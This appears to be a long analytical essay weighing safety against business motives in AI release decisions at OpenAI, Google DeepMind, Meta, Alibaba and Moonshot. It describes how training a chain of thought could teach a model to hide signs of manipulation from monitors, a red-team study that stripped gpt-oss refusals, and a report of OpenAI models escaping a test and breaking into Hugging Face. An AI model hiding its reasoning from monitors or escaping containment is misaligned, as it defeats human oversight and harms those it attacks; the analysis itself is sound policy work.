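OpenAI hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. If it trained the model to keep that text polite and within policy, the model might learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI therefore did not train the model this way, and it hid the chain of thought because the text might contain things the company didn't want users to see.

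This is a good reason not to train the chain of thought, but a weaker reason to hide it from everyone. OpenAI could have monitored an untrained chain while letting developers read it. The competitive reason explains hiding it from developers too. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted that reason as a wish to stop others from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning, a form of distillation.

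Two later events support Willison's reading. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that displayed its full reasoning. When asked whether OpenAI would show its models' reasoning, chief executive Sam Altman credited this competitor's product, rather than a new safety finding, for changing the company's thinking. He promised a more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History” Regarding Open Source*.

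In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models, and anyone running them could read their full chain of thought. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) explains that the company had again not trained the chain of thought directly. OpenAI advised developers not to show it to their users and hoped that researchers would use it to build their own monitoring systems. So OpenAI thought developers could safely have raw reasoning, at least from a model of that strength. Hiding it would also have protected much less here, because a competitor with the weights can copy the model without its reasoning.

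### The turn back to open weights

Sutskever had told Vincent that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Altman publicly argued against OpenAI's closed approach. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he did so during a question session on Reddit, shortly after DeepSeek's success. Willison (2025) quotes the full answer, in which Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't its highest priority.

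Industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) broader commercial reasons. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made a completely closed approach harder to justify. None of these reasons depended on open weights having become less dangerous. DeepSeek's release did reduce the marginal risk of OpenAI releasing a similar model, since people could already download R1, but Altman's answer wasn't about risk.

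OpenAI postponed its new open-weight model twice. In June 2025, Altman delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he delayed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

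The second explanation is a little more believable because OpenAI didn't cite safety for the first delay, in June. A company that used safety as an excuse for any delay would probably have done so then too. But the second delay lasted only about three weeks, so it did OpenAI little harm.

### Testing the worst that an attacker could do

OpenAI had a more informative test than waiting for misuse. Its researchers took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two new models, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could before anyone else could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

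OpenAI's researchers first removed almost all of the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and this didn't damage its other abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser and learned from specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. The hacking version practised on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

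Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that level. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four other tests that they ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was much worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking version did worse than o3. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

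The researchers also measured marginal risk by testing three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, another open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk.

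OpenAI didn't retrain the Chinese models, although an attacker could. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss would add, which would work against OpenAI's interest in releasing it. The choice of baseline is more worrying. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio tests had finished. A baseline that changes this quickly is prone to the problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

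The study also found that OpenAI's safeguards were weak. Modest effort was enough to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended almost entirely on the model not being capable enough to do serious harm. That argument would not hold for a sufficiently capable model, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

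OpenAI ran the study itself and wanted to release the model, so a favourable result deserves some suspicion. But three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and the company adopted many of their suggestions. It also published the embarrassing result about its data filtering. Most importantly, the danger level was defined in advance, and a retrained model that exceeded that level would have made the release very hard to defend. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would then have cancelled the release.

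### What OpenAI gave away and what it kept

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, almost six years earlier. On reasoning tests, the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI sold through its API, and it could run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Giving it away could cost OpenAI some sales. But OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, and in the announcement it recommended its paid API to anyone who wanted image handling, built-in tools or easy integration.

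There were both safety and business reasons for this compromise, since a model about as capable as free competitors adds little danger and its owner loses little by releasing it. The timing is better evidence of motive, because OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights closed after it had learned to manage misuse, and returned to open weights after DeepSeek had changed the market. The commercial change seems to have prompted OpenAI to release an open-weight model, while the safety tests helped determine whether this particular model was acceptable.

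OpenAI has continued to mix open and closed releases. In July 2026 it published the code of Codex Security, a command-line tool that scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, but kept the scanner itself in a limited trial for approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). That month OpenAI also signed an open letter on open-weight models, but it gave up far less by signing than it would have by releasing another model. The US government requested OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6, so they are weak evidence of the company's own motives.

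The published code for Codex Security is of limited use to attackers or competitors without the scanner. Criminals could use the scanner, so OpenAI has a plausible safety reason to vet customers, but Constantin describes the product as a direct challenge to Anthropic's Claude Security. OpenAI's approval decisions would be better evidence of its motive than the restriction itself. If it turned away anonymous buyers but admitted reputable security firms that compete with it, the vetting would be hard to explain as a way to protect its business.

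## AlphaFold 3: code withheld from a published paper

In May 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published a scientific paper about its biology model AlphaFold 3 but withheld the code. People offered both biosecurity and business as explanations. Google DeepMind discussed the two separately and used them to justify different restrictions, so each restriction can be checked against the reason given for it.

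### What the model predicts

A protein's function in a living cell depends largely on its shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released with open code in 2021, predicted the shapes of individual proteins. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts how they fit together. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) explains that the list can include DNA, RNA and *ligands*, which are small molecules, including many drugs, that attach to larger ones. A drug company can therefore use the model to study how a possible drug would attach to its target. Kahn's *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (2024) reports that, in the developers' own tests, the model accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best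 earlier software.

Biologists wanted the code so they could check such figures and build on the model. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center peer-reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, his review described how other researchers had used AlphaFold 2's code to run predictions in bulk and adapt the method to particular types of protein. Google DeepMind had not offered those uses itself.

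### A paper without code

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature* on 8 May with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a computer can't run, instead of code. Johnson (2024) points out in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that *Nature*'s policy is for authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they didn't show him the revised version.

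Researchers could use the model only through AlphaFold Server, a free website with three main limits. Users could run at most ten predictions a day, a limit Google DeepMind soon raised to 20. They could choose ligands only from a fixed list, so they couldn't test a new drug molecule. They also had to agree not to use the server commercially.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the exception in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal considers many factors when deciding about code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing general policy and didn't say that biosecurity had settled this case. *Nature* gave a different justification in an editorial on 22 May. It said that most research is now privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, and that the journal wanted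 companies to submit more of it.

The editorial's reason explains the exception better than a safety concern does. The critics estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. That would stop an amateur but not a well-funded weapons programme, so an editor who seriously feared misuse of the model would have worried about printing the pseudocode too.

### What Google DeepMind said about danger and about business

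On launch day, Google DeepMind published its own risk assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported that the company had consulted more than 50 experts in fields ranging from virology to national security, and had compared the model with other prediction tools and with a public database that already contained structures of viral proteins. It made a marginal-risk argument for release, concluding that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released" and didn't materially increase risk compared with those tools.

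Griffin and colleagues gave no measurements, and their conclusion fits awkwardly with an announcement that called the model far more accurate than anything else available. The two claims could both be true, because an attacker would still need to make the molecules in a laboratory, and better predictions might not help much with that. "Released" meant released through the server, the only access the company was offering, so Griffin and colleagues hadn't strictly said that publishing the weights would be safe.

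Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of AI science, gave the commercial reason when he told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs is a sister company that Google DeepMind spun out to develop drugs. Demis Hassabis ran both companies at the time, and Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 in partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis.

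Johnson, a doctoral student who signed the scientists' protest letter, looked for a statement from Google DeepMind that it had limited access for biosecurity reasons and found none. The company's safety assessment supported releasing the model, and the reason it gave for the limits was commercial.

### Matching the restrictions to the reasons

Google DeepMind could have had motives it didn't mention, so the restrictions themselves are worth checking.

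| Restriction in May 2024 | Effect on someone making a weapon | Effect on Isomorphic's competitors |
|---|---|---|
| No code or weights | Google can monitor users and refuse requests | They can't run or adapt the model |
| A few viral proteins blocked | A small obstacle | Almost none |
| No commercial use | Almost none | Shuts them out |
| Fixed list of ligands | Might hinder someone designing a poison | They can't test new drugs |
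| Ten predictions a day | Little, if the work concerns one virus | They can't screen molecules in bulk |

The ban on commercial use is the clearest case. Pharmaceutical companies will obey it because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. A terrorist won't care about breaking the terms, and the ban may not even apply to them, since terrorism isn't usually commercial. The ban also excludes vaccine makers, whose work Google DeepMind counted among the benefits of AI for biosecurity.

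The daily quota would also do little to stop someone developing a weapon. Dunbrack said that a cell biologist interested in one protein interaction could manage with a few predictions, whereas people developing new methods needed to run large numbers. Someone trying to modify a single virus has needs closer to the cell biologist's. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch calculated that a dozen students could together run about 7,000 predictions a month under the higher quota. Isomorphic benefited from the quota, but computing costs could also explain it, so it is weaker evidence of motive than the commercial ban.

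The ligand list is harder to classify. A tool that shows how any small molecule attaches to a human protein might help someone design a poison, and a list of approved molecules would prevent that. But Griffin and colleagues didn't mention this danger or describe the list as a precaution. The only server restriction they presented as a safety measure was the block on a small number of viral sequences, which they called a trial for screening future, more powerful models.

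Other developers' rules show how access is restricted when the concern is misuse. EvolutionaryScale's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires customers of the company's protein models to disclose any work on "sequences of concern", and the company may then limit their access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise treats managed access as a way to ensure responsible use. Under rules like these, access depends on what a user intends to do with the tool, so a drug company could get access while a malicious academic would be refused.

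In 2023, Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but openly said it was withholding parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". It withheld more of AlphaFold 3 despite claiming less danger, which is hard to explain if safety was the decisive motive.

### The letter and the November release

Scientists began complaining within an hour of publication. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature* that more than 1,050 people endorsed, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. But they objected that Google DeepMind had taken the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper without letting anyone reproduce the results. They thought that much disclosure would have been fine for an announcement on a company website.

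After the letter passed 500 signatures, Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's chief AI officer, promised to release the model for academic use, including its weights, within six months. They made the promise less than three weeks after the launch and cited no new safety finding. A petition doesn't make a model less dangerous, so the promise suggests that danger was not the obstacle to release in early May.

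Google DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, when it released the weights and the *inference code*, which runs a trained model but doesn't train a new one. Later that month, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) added a link to the code to the scientific record. VentureBeat's headline, *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaFold 3*, overstated the release, because the code's Creative Commons licence prohibited commercial use.

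The weights came with stricter terms. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits them to non-commercial organisations such as universities and government bodies, and Google decides each request at its "sole discretion". Users may not share the weights outside their organisation or train a similar model on the predictions (distillation). Each downloaded file contains a unique identifier, so Google can trace a leak. The identifier and the checks on applicants would help against both misuse and competitors, but none of the key terms Google highlights on the form concerns pathogens or weapons.

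The release weakened the one restriction that Google DeepMind had justified on safety grounds. A university with its own copy of the weights can run predictions without the server, where the company blocked viral sequences. The release still excluded Isomorphic's competitors. A company worried mainly about weapons would more likely have kept the weights on its servers and admitted drug companies that passed a security check.

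### Scientists build their own versions

Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode within weeks of the paper. Like the developers who forked Redis and Terraform, they were replacing something they couldn't freely use, but they had no open version to copy and had to train a new model. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes one result, OpenFold3. Woody Sherman, who chairs the project's executive committee, founded a drug company, Psivant Therapeutics. Google's terms bar such companies from using the original weights.

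Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another open-source model, Boltz-2, in 2025. It also predicts how strongly a potential drug attaches to a protein, which normally takes heavy physics calculations. By February 2026, models designed like AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

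Good substitutes reduce the safety benefit of withholding the original, as the Brown University replica did for GPT-2, and they also reduce the commercial value of withholding it. That may be why Google DeepMind later relaxed the licence on the AlphaFold 3 code. By mid-2026 its repository, *AlphaFold 3*, offered the code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, though the notice there includes no reason for the change. The weights remained under separate terms, so a company could use the code but had to find or train its own weights.

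### What the companies kept closed in 2026

Isomorphic disclosed far less about its next model, IsoDDE, a "drug design engine" it announced in February 2026. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and ligands fit together, but its 27-page report gives little information about how the system works. Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, called its models "profoundly different" from others, and the company told reporters it had no plans to reveal how they differ. Scientific American's account mentions drug deals potentially worth billions of pounds but no safety reason for the secrecy.

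Isomorphic did what the letter had asked in one respect, by announcing a commercial product on its own website and not seeking a journal's approval for results that nobody could reproduce. But outsiders learned much less than they had from the AlphaFold 3 paper, which partly supports *Nature*'s argument for compromising with companies. There is no evidence that the protest caused the secrecy. Competition is enough to explain it, since Patsnap Synapse lists recent models from Chai Discovery, Nabla Bio and Iambic that are also proprietary.

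The commercial stake has kept growing. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, partly to expand its "proprietary" engine. Google DeepMind meanwhile dissolved its AlphaFold team, though the public database and server stayed online. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* adds that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

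Google has used similar terms for AlphaGenome, a later model that predicts how parts of the genome function. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* again let Google decide who gets access to the weights. The key terms, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, ban commercial use and most training of other models on AlphaGenome's predictions.

The companies now talk more about biosecurity. In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* described giving "trusted partners" access to their models and using IsoDDE to design treatments during outbreaks. It didn't say that IsoDDE was closed because it was dangerous. That month Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company wouldn't launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity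 programme to fight biological threats*, King said that this threshold hadn't been reached.

### What Kohli's admission does to the safety reason

A company has little reason to invent a commercial motive, so Kohli's statement is strong evidence of one. To use made-up figures, if a fifth of companies that withhold a model mainly for business would admit it, and one in fifty of those that withhold mainly for safety would say the same thing, the likelihood ratio for safety over business is one-tenth. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely would then put the chance that safety was the main one at about 9%. Google DeepMind was more open with AlphaFold 2, before Isomorphic had a drug business to protect. That also suggests a commercial motive for withholding AlphaFold 3's code, although people also worried less about AI and biological weapons at the time of AlphaFold 2.

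The same frankness makes Google DeepMind's narrower safety claim easier to believe. The company could have used biosecurity as an excuse for withholding the code, but it ruled that out on launch day by announcing that the danger was small. It said it blocked a few viral sequences for safety, and there is little reason to doubt this because the block did not help Isomorphic's sales. Its conclusion that the model was safe to release deserves more caution, because the company wanted to launch it.

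Admitting a commercial motive is less helpful when a company doesn't say which restrictions that motive explains. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentioned competition and safety in the same sentence, so a reader could easily trust the safety reason because the commercial one was honest. Kohli's statement was specific enough to prevent that. If Isomorphic says that IsoDDE must stay closed for biosecurity, outsiders could ask whether its pharmaceutical partners have to disclose work on dangerous pathogens, as EvolutionaryScale's customers do, or only have to pay.

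## Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot: open-weight developers that closed or stayed open

Google DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away before its sister company had a drug business to protect, and held AlphaFold 3 back afterwards. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, similarly published its language models' weights while it had no AI model to sell, then began withholding the weights of its best models as it moved towards charging for them. Alibaba and Moonshot, two Chinese companies, also attracted many users with models that anyone could download. In autumn 2026 Alibaba launched a flagship model without publishing its weights, while Moonshot published the weights of its flagship after trying to make it worse at hacking.

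### Why openness cost Meta so little

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026), the models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why Meta published Llama in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He thought Meta would lose little by giving away any one model, because competitors would soon match it. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way publishing a model would undercut a closed developer's.

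The essay also claimed that openness was safer because more people could examine an open model, and because governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off attackers who had the same model. But the passage about revenue is the better guide to what Meta would do later, because if Meta started selling access, it would have a reason to close its models even if they were no more dangerous than before.

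### The memo of July 2025

A year later Zuckerberg published a Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that far surpasses people. He still promised to share the benefits widely, but warned of "novel safety concerns" and said the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might open-source less.

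Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged a possible shift on an earnings call the same day, but played it down. He told investors that Meta had never published everything, and that some models were getting so large that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety, so he didn't contradict the memo, but the memo had left out the point about competitors.

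Signs of a commercial motive also predated the memo. Two weeks earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that senior members of Meta's new AI laboratory were discussing whether to drop Behemoth, its most powerful open model, and develop a closed one. Behemoth had done poorly in internal tests. But Zuckerberg had already stated the safety condition in April 2024, when Meta was still publishing its best models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop if releasing a model became irresponsible.

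### What Meta opened and kept in 2026

| 2026 | Model | Weights | What Meta said |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed | It hoped to open later versions |
| August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open, under Apache 2.0 | Powerful AI should be widely distributed |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | It wouldn't say whether it would open them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Nothing at launch, then "security and performance" |
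| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open, under Meta's own licence | It had added safety training and met its release thresholds |

Muse Spark was a sharp break with Llama. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside developers could use it only if Meta selected them for a private trial.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights closed. It reports that the model fell "within safe margins" for every severe risk the company measured, "given its deployment context". For biological and chemical weapons, Meta relied partly on the model's refusals and on guardrails in the surrounding system, which people running their own copy could remove or leave out. For hacking, it found that the model lacked the ability to carry out the attacks it feared, which would be reassuring no matter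 who ran the model. Meta could therefore have given a respectable safety reason for withholding the weights, at least for biological weapons.

In August, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026) described as its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that this would happen within a few weeks. The open release took more than nine weeks, and by then Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with further safety training. If so, Meta kept its promise, but the model was no longer its best by the time it was opened.

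The safety work may explain some of the delay. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company added training because open weights carry risks of their own. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, this training was meant to make the model resist misuse without guardrails around it. That addresses the weakness in the April findings, and Lambert estimates that it lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. But refusals are easy to train away, as OpenAI's researchers had shown with gpt-oss, and Meta doesn't say in its announcement whether the new safeguards held up against such an attempt. The release probably added little danger, since Lambert ranks the model behind two Chinese open-weight models from the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

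The licence protects Meta's revenue. According to Lambert, companies that use the model in their products and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Like HashiCorp's licence, it restricts businesses but not criminals.

### Safety or sales at Meta

Meta launched Muse Wonder without saying whether it would publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). In September, it had also avoided the question about Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta gave a fuller answer nine days after Wonder's launch, when its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons, Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg).

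This is a very weak safety reason. "Security" could refer to criminals misusing the model or to competitors learning how Meta built it, and it isn't obvious how closed weights improve performance. Wang was also describing a general policy and, at least in this account, cited no danger that Meta had found in Wonder.

The commercial change is much easier to document. Meta offers Wonder to developers through its API and to subscribers of its coding product (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), so it now sells access to AI models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. Constantin adds that Zuckerberg has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, which Meta has to earn back. Commercial motives were probably reason enough to keep Wonder closed. Safety concerns might have been enough too, but Meta has published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to tell.

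European law is a less convincing explanation for Meta's choices. Kitson connects the October release with the EU's AI Act, which exempts open models from some paperwork. But the exemption requires a genuinely open licence and doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. Muse Glimmer, which is small and licensed under Apache 2.0, fits the exemption better than an 816-billion-parameter model with commercial restrictions.

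### Alibaba's flagship without weights

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without open weights. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of the launch, explains that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line to have public weights. Alibaba had opened one Max model, then went back to withholding the weights with the next. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) makes the change sound bigger than it was by contrasting Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights Alibaba had published.

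Alibaba gave no reason for not publishing Qwen4-Max's weights. Its launch post promises to open smaller Qwen4 models but doesn't mention releasing the weights of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had considered misuse, since Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reports that it announced safeguards against dangerous uses. It could easily have added that the weights were too dangerous to release, but apparently it didn't.

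Size can't explain the decision either. Both Max models have 2.4 trillion parameters, but the new one uses 71 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), while the August model uses 95 billion. Anyone able to run the August model should find the new one easier to run.

The efficiency of the new model suggests a commercial motive. PyTorchKR reports that the average cost of a task in one of Alibaba's own tests fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could offer the same savings and compete with Alibaba on price. Alibaba had also redesigned parts of the model's architecture. Publishing the weights would reveal those changes, although the smaller Qwen4 models may reveal many of them anyway. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models Alibaba claimed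 to beat on coding tests, so Alibaba had a close domestic competitor.

All of this is inference, because Alibaba's silence is consistent with several motives. The case is still a useful comparison for developers who do cite safety, because a company that sells access to its best model may keep the weights closed without any safety argument. When Meta or OpenAI does the same and mentions danger, the danger may not have affected the decision.

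### Moonshot's attempt to remove the danger

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. It launched the model in autumn 2026 and then published the weights.

Filtering of this kind can probably remove only part of the danger, because much of a model's ability to hack likely comes from its general skill at programming and reasoning. A developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model for ordinary customers.

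An attacker with the weights can also train the model on the filtered-out material, much of which is public. OpenAI had already found that filtering didn't make gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology. If a developer hosts the model instead, it can still intervene, which is one argument for what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The filtering justifies Moonshot's release only if the model would have been too capable at hacking to publish without it and is safe enough with it. Otherwise, either the filtering was unnecessary or Moonshot should have withheld the weights. Filtering may also help against amateurs who use the model as it comes and wouldn't know how to retrain it.

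Moonshot may have given up some ability that customers wanted, which would be evidence of a genuine safety motive, but the model was still strong enough for Alibaba to compare Qwen4-Max with it. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to look responsible, because American officials had considered banning Chinese open models in July, after its Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, and it would have lost customers under a ban. It could have filtered the training data because it feared hackers or because it feared losing the American market.

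Even so, the attempt makes it harder for other developers to present withholding as the only option. A developer that says its weights are too dangerous to publish could report which abilities it tried to remove and how dangerous the model remained. If the model was still very dangerous after a serious attempt, the case for withholding would be stronger.

### The companies that asked for open weights

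The threat of a ban united much of the industry. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 had signed it by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined late, although both offer mostly closed models.

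The letter says open weights spread AI more widely, encourage competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It admits that nobody can recall released weights, but argues that openness may be safer because outsiders can find and fix weaknesses, as they do in open-source software. The comparison is flawed because people who run a database install security fixes to protect themselves, while someone who uses an AI model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version.

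Three days later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is from that month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed AI tools refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

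This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse them. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because the developer of a closed model could have given verified defenders a less restricted version. But Hugging Face would then have needed another company's approval during an attack, and might have had to send it sensitive data.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that business interests lie behind much of this support:

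- Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic want to rely less on its chips, so it has reason to want other customers.
- Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, gets cheaper models that it can adapt. Its president openly welcomed the pressure on prices.
- OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, having had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

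Microsoft's copy of the letter also lists Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Amazon and Microsoft both offer Muse Spark Open through their cloud platforms, so they can earn money from models that other companies paid to develop. Elastic complained about this arrangement in 2021, and by 2026 it was a founding partner in Nvidia's alliance.

Meta had its own reasons to campaign for openness. Nolan (2026) suggests that returning to openness could help Meta regain momentum after disappointing models and win government support. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who favours open AI but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

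Zuckerberg's essay also defended distillation, on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta is less permissive with its own model, Muse Spark Open. Lambert explains that the licence's conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers can safely train on those outputs.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published at the end of July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or hostile governments.

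Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine from evidence whether open weights were more dangerous. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open weights safer.

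His position deserves the same suspicion as Nvidia's. Opposing a ban went against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes him a little more believable, but he did so only under pressure and after many larger companies had objected. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Even testing open and closed models equally could favour closed ones, because testers would have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. That assumption may be right, but Anthropic would still benefit from it.

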